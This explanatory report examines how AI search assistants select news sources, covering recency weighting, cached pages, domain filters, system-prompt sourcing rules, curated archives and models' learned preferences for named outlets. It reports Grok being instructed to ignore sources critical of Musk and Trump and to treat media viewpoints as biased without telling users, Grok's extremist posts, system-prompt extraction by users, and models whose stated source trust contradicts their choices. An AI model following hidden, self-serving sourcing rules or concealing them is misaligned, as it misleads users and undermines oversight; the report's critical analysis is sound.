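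Every model's top ten shifted toward newer passages. The average shift ranged from 0.82 years for Qwen2.5-72B on one collection to 4.78 years for LLaMA3-8B on the other. GPT-4o's was 1.3 to 1.4 years. GPT-3.5-turbo moved one passage 95 places. Larger models were generally steadier than smaller ones from the same company.

In a second experiment, four open models chose between two passages that the judges had rated equally relevant. The researchers then dated the chosen passage 1980 and the other 2025, and asked the models to choose again. LLaMA3-8B reversed its choice in 25% of cases on average, LLaMA3-70B in 21%, Qwen2.5-7B in 12% and Qwen2.5-72B in 9%.

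These results are weaker than they seem. Ranking purely by date would have made the top ten 90 years newer, so even 4.78 years is only about 5% of the possible shift. The top ten passages also began with the ten oldest dates, so any reshuffling, even a random one, would make the top ten newer and the bottom ten older. Fang and colleagues treat every shift above zero as a sign that the model favours newer passages, but they describe no control, such as a run where every passage carried the same date. The experiment with pairs has a similar problem. The new date always went to the passage the model had just rejected, and some close choices would probably have flipped whatever the researchers had added. It's plausible that these models favoured new dates, but the percentages are best treated as upper limits.

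The models are also several generations old. *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA* (Oh, Jwa and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test on current models and has a much cleaner design, but it examines how models answer questions, not how they rank pages. The model receives two versions of one Wikipedia page, each showing when it was last revised and a collection date, which is the day someone fetched the copy. In one example, the question is about an ice hockey player's team on 16 July 2025. The older version names the Columbus Blue Jackets, and the newer version names the Boston Bruins. The researchers swapped the two collection dates, 16 and 17 July, between the versions, which does not affect which team is correct.

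When the older version carried the date in the question, five open-weight models gave the newer, correct answer 38 to 51 percentage points less often. Qwen2.5-72B fell from 77.1% to 28.3%. Telling the models not to choose by collection date barely helped. On 128 Wikipedia pages, the accuracy of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 fell by only 0.4 to 2.3 points, too little to establish any effect. At low effort, Claude's accuracy on invented records fell by 14 points, mostly because it gave longer or hedged answers rather than switching to the outdated one.

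The open models favoured a collection date that matched the question or fell close to it, more than newness itself. Swapping between dates months later had far less effect. The best current models clearly handle dates better than the small open ones, but whether that protects an assistant's users depends on which model does the reranking, and a company has every reason to use a small, cheap one for that step. The dates supplied with search results can also be confusing. RESONEO found that results from OpenAI's developer interface can include both a publication date and a crawl date, so one page may be marked as published today and crawled six days ago.

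Rerankers can also err in the opposite direction, by favouring outdated pages. *FRESCO* (An, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 rerankers on questions such as who currently coaches a football club. Each question came with one passage containing the current answer and fifty that were outdated or unhelpful, all with timestamps. The rerankers often ranked older, more detailed passages above the correct one. For Qwen3-Reranker-8B, the strongest on questions with words like "most recent", 96% of the wrong passages ranked above the correct one were outdated, though that percentage depends on how many of the fifty were outdated.

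The two sets of findings are compatible if a later date helps a passage against similar ones but does not outweigh a fuller text. That would be bad for news, because a rewrite that repeats the original's facts under a later date would gain an advantage, while a two-line correction would rank below the long article it corrects. The effect on news is a guess, since neither study set out to test news stories.

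### How old the stored copies are

A recent date on a page is only useful if the assistant also has the recent text. RESONEO, working with Jérôme Salomon of Oncrawl, reports that OpenAI keeps a cache of whole pages for ChatGPT to open, separate from its index of snippets.

The index can be badly out of date. A Wikipedia page that editors change several times a day was marked as crawled two months earlier. Of 308 Wikipedia results, 209 were between eight and ninety days old, which would fit a copy taken from Wikipedia's monthly exports instead of the live site. The copies of Reddit threads were even older. The typical thread was collected the day it was started, in some cases seven years ago, so the copy lacked most of the later replies. A ten-year window on Reddit may therefore return many opening posts but few replies. Across the index, 13% of snippets were more than a month behind OpenAI's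 latest crawl of the page.

The page cache refreshes more often, but only when someone requests a page. RESONEO put a random code on its test pages that changed with every visit, and recorded each visit on its own server. One account asked ChatGPT for a page. Twenty-two minutes later, another account in another country asked for the same page and received the same code, and the server recorded no new visit. After about half an hour a copy counts as old, but ChatGPT still serves it to the next person who asks, while fetching a new copy in the background for later requests. If nobody asks for a page for six weeks, the next reader gets six-week-old text. Salomon found copies still in use more than ninety days after OpenAI's last recorded visit.

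This matters most for corrections. Suppose the weekly misstates the pay offer and fixes the article an hour later. A request to open the page would eventually refresh the cached copy, but RESONEO found that such requests never update the snippet in the index. Only a visit from OpenAI's search crawler does that, and even then some snippets stay old. Because ChatGPT opens few of the pages it retrieves, it could keep using the uncorrected snippet in answers long after the newspaper has corrected the article. The ready-made summaries of news articles pose the same risk, because ChatGPT generates each one once and then reuses it.

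### When newer is better

Assistants have very good reason to favour newer pages for breaking news. If a union calls off a rail strike on Wednesday, a detailed article from Monday about cancelled trains is still highly relevant to a question about whether trains are running, but its information is now wrong. Retrieving such a page may do more harm than not searching at all. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) is about outdated documents that override answers a model would otherwise have got right.

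Even the 30-day half-life that pushed the investigation down the rankings would be too long here. If Monday's article has a relevance of 0.9 and Wednesday's brief announcement has 0.8, the article still scores 0.86 after two days and stays on top. Reversing the order would take a half-life under 12 days, which would push almost all investigative work far down the rankings. No single value suits both questions, so a sensible system has to judge how quickly each subject changes. ChatGPT's varying windows appear to serve this purpose.

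An and colleagues tested the effect of applying recency too broadly by scoring rerankers out of 100 on how high they ranked the right passages. TempRALM, which adds recency to the relevance score, raised the result on changing facts from 62 to 78 but lowered it on stable facts from 61 to 40. *Local Citation Recommendation Without Graph Signals* (2026) reports that, in a search for papers that review articles cite, merging in a ranking by publication date also generally made the results worse, whatever its weight.

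Sometimes the older source is the right one. A question about what a minister promised before an election needs coverage from that time, and a question about conduct in 2015 may need the law as it stood then. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026), a paper on questions about statutes, notes that recency bias can arise both when a system retrieves passages and when the model reasons over them.

Recency weighting also gives publishers a reason to change dates without changing much else. Fang and colleagues cite earlier research showing that most web page updates are minor, and point out that even a corrected typo can reset the date. In the illustrative example, that would raise the investigation's score from 0.23 to 0.90. Search consultants already advise clients to keep pages fresh. Suganthan recommends making real changes within the 30-day window to pages that answer buying questions, and Yesilyurt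 tells site owners that frequent updates are better than "static perfection". A weekly with three reporters probably won't find time for such updates, which a large publisher can automate.

The most serious objection for journalism is that favouring newer pages rewards the outlet that rewrites a story over the one that did most of the reporting, because a rewrite is always newer than the original. A search system could avoid this by grouping near-identical stories and favouring the earliest, but it would have to identify which one is the original.

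The loss on stable facts, at least, is avoidable. An and colleagues searched for better wording for the instructions sent to the reranker with each query. With one version, the reranker scored 78 on changing facts, as high as TempRALM, and its score on stable facts stayed at 61.

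## Approved lists, blocked lists and written instructions about sources

Ranking formulas and recency settings favour some outlets without naming any. Companies and developers can also name outlets, or kinds of outlet, in approved lists, blocked lists and written instructions. These methods differ mainly in how much of the source selection they leave to the language model.

A hard filter is a list that the search tool enforces. An allowlist contains the only domains a search may return, and a blocklist contains domains it may not return. A soft instruction is a request in the system prompt to prefer or avoid certain sources, which the model may not follow. With a closed collection, the assistant searches only documents that somebody vetted beforehand instead of the web. Some products also let users choose the outlets they want.

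Suppose a developer is building a travel assistant in the week of the rail strike. If the developer allows only the train operators' websites or a closed collection of official notices, the regional weekly can't appear. If the developer writes "prefer official sources" in the prompt, the weekly might still appear. If passengers can pick their own outlets, whether it appears depends on how many have heard of it.

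### Filters that the search tool enforces

OpenAI's developer guide uses questions about semaglutide, a drug for diabetes and weight loss, to illustrate both instructions and filters. In one example, the prompt asks the model to prioritise peer-reviewed research, health organisations, regulators and drug companies' earnings reports. In another, a filter restricts the search to five sites: PubMed (an index of medical papers), ClinicalTrials.gov, the World Health Organization and two American health agencies. This excludes newspapers, which is reasonable for a question about doses but would keep out an investigation into how the manufacturer markets the drug. The example also blocks Reddit, Quora and Wikipedia, which seems redundant, since none of them is on the allowlist.

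Anthropic lets a developer use an allowlist or a blocklist in a request, but not both. According to Anthropic's *Server tools*, an entry for a domain also covers its subdomains, while an entry for a subdomain covers only that subdomain. Search entries can also include a path, so a developer could block a newspaper's opinion section and keep its news. The same entry wouldn't stop Claude from opening an opinion piece with its page-fetching tool, which matches only whole domains. An organisation can also set its own list. In a September 2025 version of its search guide, Anthropic said individual requests could narrow the organisation's list but not widen it.

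Filters don't always work as documented. *ChatGPT-interpreted vs Raw* reports that OpenAI's filters produced an error message on nearly every run in March 2026. The one success was an allowlist that returned two Associated Press pages. In *Web_search filters.blocked_domains appears to be ignored in some cases*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer reported that blocked sites appeared among the sources in 13 of 213 tests, and that the number varied between 5 and 65 when the tests were repeated. Someone who replied couldn't reproduce the problem, and the developer didn't see it again in two or three later runs, so it may have been temporary. Such a leak is worse than an error message because a developer who isn't checking the source list won't notice it.

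Even a filter that works perfectly applies only to the search, not to what the model learned in training.

An allowlist also excludes every outlet its author didn't think of, which puts new and local publications at a disadvantage. A blocklist admits any site that isn't on it, so the operators of networks that plant propaganda for chatbots can get around it by registering new domains.

### What system prompts have said about sources

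Companies have published some of their system prompts, and users have extracted others by prompting a model to repeat its instructions. Extracted prompts are weaker evidence because the model may have reproduced them inaccurately and the company may have changed them since.

Anthropic publishes the main system prompts for its Claude apps. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) says these carry explicit instructions on political neutrality into every conversation. The prompts published in 2025 left out the search tool's instructions, but a copy of those leaked that May. It told Claude to favour original sources, such as company blogs, peer-reviewed papers and government sites, over aggregators and secondary sources, and to skip low-quality sources such as forums unless specifically relevant.

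Most editors would agree with that as general advice, but on a question about the strike, a model that took it literally would give the company's account of the pay offer priority over the reporting on it. The original source for the offer is the operator's press release, and a newspaper article that checks the release against the union's figures is a secondary source.

The best-known cases concern Grok. In February 2025, users asked Grok 3 who spread the most misinformation on X and looked at the reasoning it displayed. They found an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Musk owns xAI and was working for Trump's administration at the time. xAI had not published this prompt, though Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said the company deliberately let users see its prompts if they asked for them. He said that an employee who had come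 from OpenAI and hadn't yet absorbed xAI's culture had made the change without asking anyone, that Musk had played no part, and that xAI reversed the change as soon as users pointed it out.

The instruction is odd even as a biased sourcing rule, because it excluded sources based on their conclusions. Grok could still cite a newspaper on the economy, but not the same newspaper's report that Musk had spread a falsehood. An audit that counted how often Grok cited each newspaper would probably have missed this.

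In May 2025, xAI began publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub after Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, which xAI blamed on an unauthorised change to the prompt. Outsiders could therefore see the instructions xAI added in early July. xAI told Grok to look for diverse sources representing all parties when a question involved current events, and to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased", adding that Grok didn't need to repeat this to the user. It also told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated.

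On 8 July Grok posted antisemitic messages on X, some praising Hitler. xAI deleted the line about political incorrectness that day. In its apology on 12 July, xAI said that a change to code outside the language model had restored old instructions for 16 hours, including one to mirror the tone of the post Grok was answering. According to xAI, these instructions led Grok to echo extremist users. The explanation didn't mention the line about the media, and there's no good evidence that this line caused the posts.

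Read narrowly, the line about the media is defensible, because it covers "subjective viewpoints" and many newsrooms would tell a reporter to treat an opinion column with suspicion. But the warning didn't cover politicians, companies or people posting on X, who also have viewpoints, and Grok uses X posts heavily.

xAI's account also shows a limit of publishing prompts. If it's right, Grok spent those 16 hours following instructions that xAI had retired, so anyone relying on the current published prompt would have had the wrong idea of what Grok had been told.

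### A trusted list tested in Iceland

The best evidence on how much a list of trusted sites in the prompt changes a model's choice of sources comes from Iceland. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026) tested Evrópuvefurinn, a University of Iceland service that answers questions about the European Union. The service is state-funded but editorially independent. The university was reviving it before the referendum of 29 August 2026 on whether Iceland should resume talks on joining the EU.

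The researchers used a language model to generate 287 questions from material in the public debate. Google's Gemini models answered each question twice. For one answer, the model could use only about 670 articles from the service's archive, which experts had written and editors had approved between 2011 and 2013. For the other, it searched the open web, with a prompt that listed trusted sites and advised against blogs, opinion columns and partisan pages. Between May and July 2026, five reviewers assessed 449 of the 574 answers. They scored each answer on seven yes-or-no criteria and separately flagged any cited source they thought unfit.

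| | Vetted archive | Open web |
|---|---|---|
| Answers reviewed | 262 | 187 |
| Answers with at least one flagged source | 6% | 35% |
| Reviews finding that the answer addressed the question | 48.5% | 91.5% |
| Of those, reviews finding it factually accurate | 89% | 85% |
| Of those, reviews finding it publishable with minor edits | 87% | 72% |

The archive's main weakness was coverage. Nobody had updated it since 2013, and when it held nothing relevant, the model's answer was usually that it had found nothing. That counts as a failure on the reviewing form, but for a public service before a referendum it's much better than a guess. When the archive did cover a question, the answers were at least as good as those from the web.

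The open web nearly always had pages on the subject, but the reviewers often objected to them. Of their 110 flags on web pages, 87 were for untrustworthiness and 23 for irrelevance. The most common complaints were that a page was partisan, that it was an opinion piece, and that the answer should have cited the primary source. The 35% figure makes the problem sound more common than it was among individual links. The reviewed answers cited 1,088 sources, and the reviewers flagged about a tenth of them.

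Answers with flagged sources were no worse at addressing the question, and reviewers found no significant difference in how well they read, so a reader couldn't have spotted the weak sourcing from the prose. But reviewers judged only 47% of them publishable, compared with 81% of answers without flagged sources.

In a separate experiment, Einarsson and colleagues ran the 287 questions through web search twice more, once with the trusted list in the prompt and once without it. The list raised the share of citations that went to listed sites from 12% to 21%. The number of these citations rose from roughly 160 to 250, or from just over one for every two answers to nearly one per answer.

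The effect may be this small because only the model receives the prompt. The search engine ranks pages without using the list, so the model may have few listed pages to choose from.

Einarsson and colleagues conclude that a prompt "nudges retrieval; it does not govern it". That's fair, but the list they published suggests that closer compliance might have worsened the answers in the test, which was about an Icelandic referendum. Most of the list's 97 entries are EU bodies, governments, statistical offices and international organisations. The eleven entries under reputable news outlets include Reuters, Politico's European edition and an Irish fishing publication, but none publishes in Icelandic. The list omits RÚV, the public broadcaster and Iceland's most widely used news source, and Vísir, a large news site that the public considers almost as independent as RÚV. Using the list as a hard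 filter would have excluded both.

Strangely, the system that the reviewers assessed never cited RÚV in its 287 web answers, yet RÚV received 50 citations in each run of the experiment, with and without the list. The model, questions and search tool were the same, and the prompt was nearly the same. But the experiment required the model to return citations in a structured format, whereas the original system wrote a reference list at the end of ordinary text. The runs also took place a few days apart. The original system cited Útvarp Saga, a radio station opposed to EU membership, in 30 answers, and reviewers flagged it more often than any other outlet. In the experiment, it received only 10 citations in each run.

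The study can't separate the effect of the format from that of the few days' delay. Either explanation makes an assistant's editorial policy harder to describe, because an outlet went from absent to regularly cited as a result of something nobody would have thought of as a decision about sources. The difference was much larger than any the written list produced.

The ratings have several limitations. The reviewers, whom the paper calls experts, were five students with a background in European affairs: three master's students, one doctoral student and one undergraduate. Only 82 of the 449 answers had more than one reviewer, and two reviewers independently flagged a source in only six answers, so it is unclear how much they would agree on what is untrustworthy. They could also see which answers came from the web. Most importantly, the form let them flag archive articles only as outdated, and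 web pages only as untrustworthy or irrelevant. The 6% and the 35% therefore measure different things, and the gap between them doesn't show how much more trustworthy the archive was.

Einarsson and colleagues acknowledge that specialists in EU affairs might lean towards membership, which could affect their view of an anti-EU station. They tried to limit this bias by asking about editorial standards instead of political positions. An independent survey lends the reviewers' judgement some support: only 15% of Icelanders with an opinion consider Útvarp Saga independent of political interests, compared with 62% for RÚV.

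### Sending voters to named bodies

For election questions, companies choose a source themselves and connect it to the product instead of relying on the model to find a good one. In 2024, OpenAI told California legislators that ChatGPT referred users to CanIVote.org for certain questions about American voting and to the European Parliament's website for European ones. Anthropic directed Claude's users to similar sources that year, including the UK Electoral Commission.

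The arrangements for the US midterms of November 2026 went further. According to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), by 20 October ChatGPT was getting information on registration, deadlines and voting locations from Democracy Works, a nonprofit that compiles it with election officials. The Associated Press supplied live vote counts after polls closed. In *How we're supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections*, Richardson (2026) announced that Google would use data from both organisations and from state and local governments in AI Overviews, AI Mode and the Gemini app. Anthropic showed a banner above the conversation that linked to TurboVote, which Democracy Works also runs.

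All three companies chose the same nonprofit, Democracy Works. That's probably the right decision for polling places, because there is a correct answer and election officials have it. But an error at Democracy Works could reach users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude on the same day.

The case for connecting a source directly is stronger given how assistants answered without one. *AI and Elections* (2026), by the American pro-democracy group States United, examined 402 answers about voting collected in January and February 2026, before OpenAI's Democracy Works feed went live. It found no factual errors, but ChatGPT mentioned a state's official election site in only 39.4% of its answers, though it did so in 88.2% of answers about the nearest polling place. Google's AI summaries mentioned an official site 55.6% of the time until around 2 February, when Google replaced many of them with plain lists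 of links. The figure then fell to zero, partly by definition, since a plain list has no text in which to recommend a site.

States United also found that Wikipedia accounted for 12.3% of all links, and that the assistants used it most for questions about who was running. ChatGPT's lists of candidates for governor were incomplete 88.9% of the time. A feed of polling places doesn't fix those lists, let alone settle which outlets an assistant should use to describe a candidate's record. The day before the election, McQue (2026) reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong and recommending candidates.

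### Letting readers choose

A company can leave some of these decisions to the reader. On 27 May 2026, Google announced in *New ways to find your favorite sources and original content* that it would extend Preferred Sources, a setting in which people pick the sites they like, to AI Overviews and AI Mode. Any site that publishes fresh content is eligible, so a reader could add the regional weekly. *Personalize the content you see on Search, Discover, and News* (Loew, 2026) reports that people had chosen more than 600,000 different sites by August.

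Google says the setting will label links to preferred sites in AI answers, but it doesn't say that the assistant will retrieve those sites more often or rely on them when it writes. If an answer doesn't link to the weekly's article, the label won't appear. The label may still matter to publishers, since Google says people are twice as likely to click through to a source they have chosen.

ChatGPT users have a more direct method. If a result looks wrong to them, OpenAI suggests on its help page that they ask for another search with a specific source. This can change what ChatGPT retrieves, but the user has to suspect a problem and know of a better outlet, and the people who most need a better source are often the least likely to do either.

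### Who draws up the lists

The trusted list in the Icelandic prompt came from esbvaktin.is, a fact-checking project that a doctoral student in statistics built with some help from a language model. The service reused the project's ratings because they were ready-made and documented. Many other lists probably also rely on bought or borrowed ratings, since very few developers have time to assess hundreds of news outlets.

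NewsGuard is the best-known seller of news-site ratings. The American journalists and publishers Steven Brill and Gordon Crovitz founded it in 2018. Its staff score sites from 0 to 100 on nine criteria, and it licenses the scores to advertisers and technology companies, including Microsoft. Avoiding the repeated publication of false content is worth 22 points, the most of any criterion. Correcting errors regularly is worth 12.5, disclosing ownership 7.5, and naming the people in charge and the writers 5 each. A small weekly that had never printed a false story and failed only those four smaller criteria would score 70, so a developer whose allowlist required at least 75 would exclude it.

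American conservatives have attacked NewsGuard most persistently. The Media Research Center, a conservative watchdog, has published comparisons in which right-leaning sites score well below left-leaning ones on average. In November 2024 Brendan Carr, who was about to become chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, wrote to ask Apple, Meta, Microsoft and Google's parent company about their use of NewsGuard, which he accused of helping a "censorship cartel". NewsGuard replies that it applies the same criteria to everyone and that some conservative outlets outscore liberal ones.

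Objections have also come from the left. Consortium News, an antiwar site, sued NewsGuard and the US government in 2023 after NewsGuard marked it down over its coverage of Ukraine. The site argued that NewsGuard, which had a contract with the Pentagon, was punishing dissent from American foreign policy. A federal judge dismissed the case in 2025.

Complaints from both sides don't show that a rating is fair, though companies that sell ratings like to cite them. A rater could easily be too hard on conservative sites and too trusting of official accounts of a war, in which case both sets of complaints would be justified. A gap in average scores doesn't prove bias either, since the outlets on one side may publish more false stories. To find out whether the ratings are fair, someone would have to check the individual judgements.

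Hause Lin and colleagues compared six sets of ratings, covering 11,520 domains, and found that they agreed closely (*PNAS Nexus*, 2023). A developer who replaced one set with another would therefore get a broadly similar list. The scores are therefore unlikely to be just one company's arbitrary judgments, although the raters may share assumptions about what good journalism looks like.

NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in this debate, because it publishes audits of how often chatbots repeat false claims and sells AI companies data meant to reduce the problem. The audits may be sound, but buyers should know about that interest.

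Wikipedia's volunteer editors maintain a free alternative, a public list of sources they have repeatedly debated, with links to the debates. In 2017, they decided that the *Daily Mail* was generally unreliable. This openness hasn't ended the dispute. Larry Sanger, a Wikipedia co-founder who has become one of its main critics, wants Wikipedia to abolish its source blacklists because he thinks they shut out conservative media.

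A list of whole outlets also can't separate an outlet's reporting from the opinion pieces it publishes, a problem that showed up in Iceland. Reviewers flagged Vísir eight times, and every flag for untrustworthiness was on an opinion piece contributed by a member of the public. A single score for Vísir would misjudge either those pieces or the newsroom's own reporting. Anthropic's path filters could separate the two if the site keeps opinion under its own address, but whoever writes the entry would have to know the site well enough to do so.

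Einarsson and colleagues are wary of approved lists for a public service because whoever maintains the list gains editorial power. They are more sympathetic to labels, issued by a body independent of the service, that would warn readers about a source without removing it. Labels suit a referendum well because a source can be unreliable for one purpose and useful for another, a distinction a blocklist can't make. Útvarp Saga is a poor source for what EU fisheries law says but a good one for what opponents of membership believe. One reviewer similarly described a source as unfit for establishing facts but "very appropriate" for describing the public debate.

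## Language models' own preferences among named outlets

An assistant can favour an outlet even if nobody has put it on a list of preferred sources, because the model sees the outlet's name or web address in the search results and has learned associations with it in training. Suppose a search returns two reports on a rail strike, one from a news agency and one from a regional weekly, and both snippets give the same facts. If the model picks the agency's report because of the agency's name, it shows a source preference, which is a tendency to choose between items with equal content based on the outlet.

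### Changing the name and keeping the story

*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, by Khan, Amani and colleagues, tests twelve small and mid-sized models from six providers, including OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft. The researchers had ChatGPT write pairs of short news stories on the same topic and put an outlet's name on each. They then asked each model to act as a news editor and choose which story to publish based on journalistic standards. They paired each of sixty outlets with every other.

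A model that ignored the names would choose each outlet about half the time. A model that followed a fixed ranking would always choose the higher-ranked outlet, and the sixty outlets' win rates would have a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of about 29 points. When GPT-4.1-Mini was asked which of two outlets had higher standards, with no stories to read, the standard deviation was 29.0, so its choices almost matched a fixed ranking. When it chose between stories, the figure was 18.1, so the names still had a large effect. Smaller models generally had weaker preferences. On the stories, the figure was 21.1 for Qwen2.5-7B and 7.6 for Qwen2.5-1.5B.

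Models with strong preferences largely agreed on which outlets they preferred. But the ranking a model gave when asked often differed from the one its choices implied. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) found the same problem with invented sources. In 38 of 195 comparisons, a model's stated preference was the opposite of the one it acted on. Asking a chatbot which newspapers it trusts is therefore a poor way to predict which ones it will use.

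Experiments like these need careful controls because models also favour some meaningless labels over others. *Labels, Sources and Routes* (2026) reports uneven choices among arbitrary labels in 743 of 1,053 test conditions, and in one test Grok 3 always chose the first option. Khan and colleagues controlled for order, and the agreement between the models they tested is hard to attribute to random quirks.

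It's less clear where the preferences come from. Khan and colleagues searched ten large collections of training text for documents containing both an outlet's name and the phrase "journalistic standards". Fox News appeared more often than CNN or the BBC, yet it ranked low and they ranked high. The preferences therefore don't simply follow how often an outlet appears with that phrase. But the counts don't separate praise from criticism, so what the documents say about each outlet may still matter. Later training also matters, because two models built on the same Llama base had very different preferences.

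### What this means for findings of a left-leaning skew

Earlier studies found that language models tend to select left-leaning news. Khan and colleagues tested whether the content of the articles explains this tendency. They used AllSides, an American site that collects coverage of the same event from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. For each of 3,855 events, the model had to choose one of three real articles. The researchers ran the test with the outlets' names shown, hidden, and swapped between political groups.

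Showing outlet names shifted most of the larger models towards left-leaning and centrist outlets. When a right-leaning article carried the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet, the models still tended to choose the article. Instructing the models not to be swayed by preconceived notions about certain news sources did little to reduce the skew and sometimes increased it.

Dai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Media Source Matters More Than Content*, measured the effect in a task closer to an assistant's real work. They gave five models 1,340 questions about events in 2024, each with one left-leaning and one right-leaning article from AllSides, and had the models write answers with citations. Their index is

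(left citations − right citations) / (left citations + right citations) × 100

GPT-4o scored 9.2, meaning that about 55 of every 100 citations went to the left-leaning article. The other models scored between 5.0 and 10.6.

Hiding the names reduced the skew but left a little of it. Swapping them moved the index further in the same direction, by about the same amount. This is what one would expect if the text and the name contributed separately, with the index reflecting text plus name when the names are correct, text alone when they're hidden, and text minus name when they're swapped. The models could hardly have been reacting to much in the text, since GPT-4o identified an article's political side 64% of the time from its text, where guessing would give 50%, and 99.8% of the time from the outlet's name. Six conventional retrieval methods, given the same articles, scored between −2.8 and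 1.6, so in this test most of the skew came from the language model.

The abstract of *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* overstates the case when it attributes the skew to trust in certain sources "rather than the content itself". According to the main text, source preferences strengthen an existing skew, and Dai and colleagues still found some skew when they hid the source names.

A preference for these names need not be political. A model might favour outlets with a reputation for accuracy, and AllSides may place more of those outlets on the left or in the centre than on the right. Swapping labels can't separate the two explanations, because the same name can signal both a political leaning and a reputation for accuracy. A better test would compare left-leaning and right-leaning outlets with similar records for accuracy. In the AllSides task, the model has to judge "journalistic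 standards", which gives it an obvious reason to consider an outlet's reputation. The models in both studies are now old, and neither study measured the citations of a live assistant.

An outlet's name can also change how a model reads an article. Park and Kim (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Media Outlet Name Bias in Large Language Models*, asked models whether articles leaned left, right or neither, and varied only the outlet named on them. The models' answers moved towards the named outlet's reputation, especially for articles with little slant of their own. The name also affected the tone of summaries. An assistant could therefore cite two outlets but summarise one outlet's article less favourably because of its name.

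Models don't always react to source names in the same way. AlphaGalileo's *AI evaluates texts without bias—until source is revealed* describes a study of 192,000 assessments in which four models agreed more than 90% of the time about texts with no source. When the researchers added fictional sources, agreement fell substantially and sometimes disappeared.

### Source preferences in full searches

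In these experiments, researchers chose the articles. In *Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026), twelve models ran their own web searches and selected from the results. This evidence is also much more recent, as the models included GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash. However, the 4,822 requests were for products, accommodation and scholarly papers, not news.

Song and colleagues used a separate model to judge which of the user's requirements each item met, without showing it the item's source. They then compared items from different sites that met the same requirements, rotating every list so that each item appeared in every position. All twelve models tested preferred some sites and avoided others in all three domains. Their preferences mostly agreed, with ten models preferring Booking.com and half avoiding Expedia.

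In some pairs, one item met one requirement fewer than the other. When the worse item came from a preferred site and the better one from an avoided site, the models chose the worse item a median of 68% of the time. When the sites were swapped, they chose the worse item 2% of the time. When a model neither clearly preferred nor avoided either site, the figure was 19%. These percentages count only cases where the model selected exactly one of the two items.

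The 68% probably overstates the effect of the name. Song and colleagues identified each model's preferred sites from the same searches, so a site could also count as preferred because its listings were better in some way the requirements missed, such as having clearer descriptions. Two further experiments address this. In one, restoring hidden web addresses and site names widened the gap between preferred and avoided sites by about 12 percentage points on average. In most models, the address alone accounted for nearly all of the change. In the other, the researchers swapped the sites shown on two matched items. Depending on the model, an item was 19 to 65 points more likely to be chosen under a preferred shop's name than under an avoided one's. For scholarly papers, probably the closest of the three domains to news, the range was 9 to 21 points.

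When a listing lacked information, the models relied on the shop's name. If a shopper set a price limit and a listing gave no price, some models' stated reason for choosing a preferred shop was that it usually had low prices. Song and colleagues tried three remedies on pairs of products that met the same requirements. They added the same acceptable price to both listings, told the model that the web address was unrelated to price, or told it that the avoided shop was usually cheap.

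| Share of choices going to the preferred shop | No change | Same price added | Told the address is irrelevant to price | Told the avoided shop is usually cheap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 68.8% | 64.9% | 67.7% | 51.7% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 95.7% | 88.6% | 96.7% | 83.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.9% | 66.2% | 83.3% | 76.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 96.4% | 93.6% | 97.7% | 73.9% |
| Tulu-3-8B | 87.6% | 59.3% | 87.5% | 75.8% |

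Telling a model to disregard the source had almost no effect, much like the instruction in the AllSides test. Dai and colleagues tried two requests for unbiased citations, and the skew got worse in nearly all cases. Giving the model a contrary belief worked better, but it only replaces one prejudice with another, and the developer has to know which source the model is avoiding. Park and Kim did reduce the effect of outlet names by using software to find better prompt wording. The trusted list in the Icelandic test had only a modest effect, though the search engine may have limited it.

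If missing information has the same effect in news, outlet names should matter most when an assistant answers from short snippets. A model can't tell from two sentences about the strike whether the reporter spoke to both the union and the operator, but it could find out by opening both articles.

### Whether it is reasonable to trust a name

One defence of source preference is that people also favour some outlets, and for good reason. An assistant can't call a union to check a reported pay offer, but an outlet's record is evidence of whether its report is right. Dai and colleagues criticise the skew in models' preferences but advise against hiding outlets' names, because that would make it easier for unreliable or planted material to get cited.

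The defence is sound as far as it goes. Suppose the agency reports pay offers correctly 95% of the time and the weekly 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. If they disagree and exactly one of them is right, the chance that it's the agency is

(0.95 × 0.20) / (0.95 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.80) = 0.83

A model with no other information should use the agency's figure. If the weekly's record were 94%, the same calculation would give the agency a 0.55 probability of being right when the two disagree. The model would still use the agency's figure every time, although the weekly would be right in almost half of those disputes. So a preference that is reasonable in each answer can be a bad policy across thousands of them, at least if the assistant could have opened the articles or reported both figures.

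The calculation also assumes that the model prefers more accurate sources, and the evidence for that is mixed. Schuster and colleagues gave 13 open-weight models conflicting facts about invented people, places and organisations, attributed to invented sources. Most models ranked government bodies first, newspapers second, and individuals and social media users last, which is a sensible order. Most also slightly preferred a newspaper from the place in question, which would help the weekly. But all of them favoured newspapers with higher circulation, which measures fame more than accuracy. Repeating a claim from a less credible source could also make models prefer it to a more credible source's claim, though repetition doesn't make a claim more likely to be true.

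Trust in an outlet should also depend on the subject. In YouGov's *Trust in Media 2026* (2026), Americans were 50 percentage points more likely to call The Weather Channel trustworthy than untrustworthy, against 22 points for The Wall Street Journal, but that is no reason to prefer The Weather Channel for a story about a pay dispute. Models can make this kind of distinction. Khan and colleagues found that they chose the New England Journal of Medicine 96% of the time for medical papers and 19% for computer vision papers. The effect was weaker for news outlets, perhaps because most of them cover a wide range of subjects. The same models handled credentials less well, often treating an outlet's age differently depending on whether the prompt gave its age in years or its founding date.

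Trust in a name should matter less once the model has the information it needs. In the shopping test, Qwen3.5-27B still chose the preferred shop 94% of the time when both listings showed the same price. Some of that could be reasonable, since shops differ in delivery and returns, but the preference looks more like habit.

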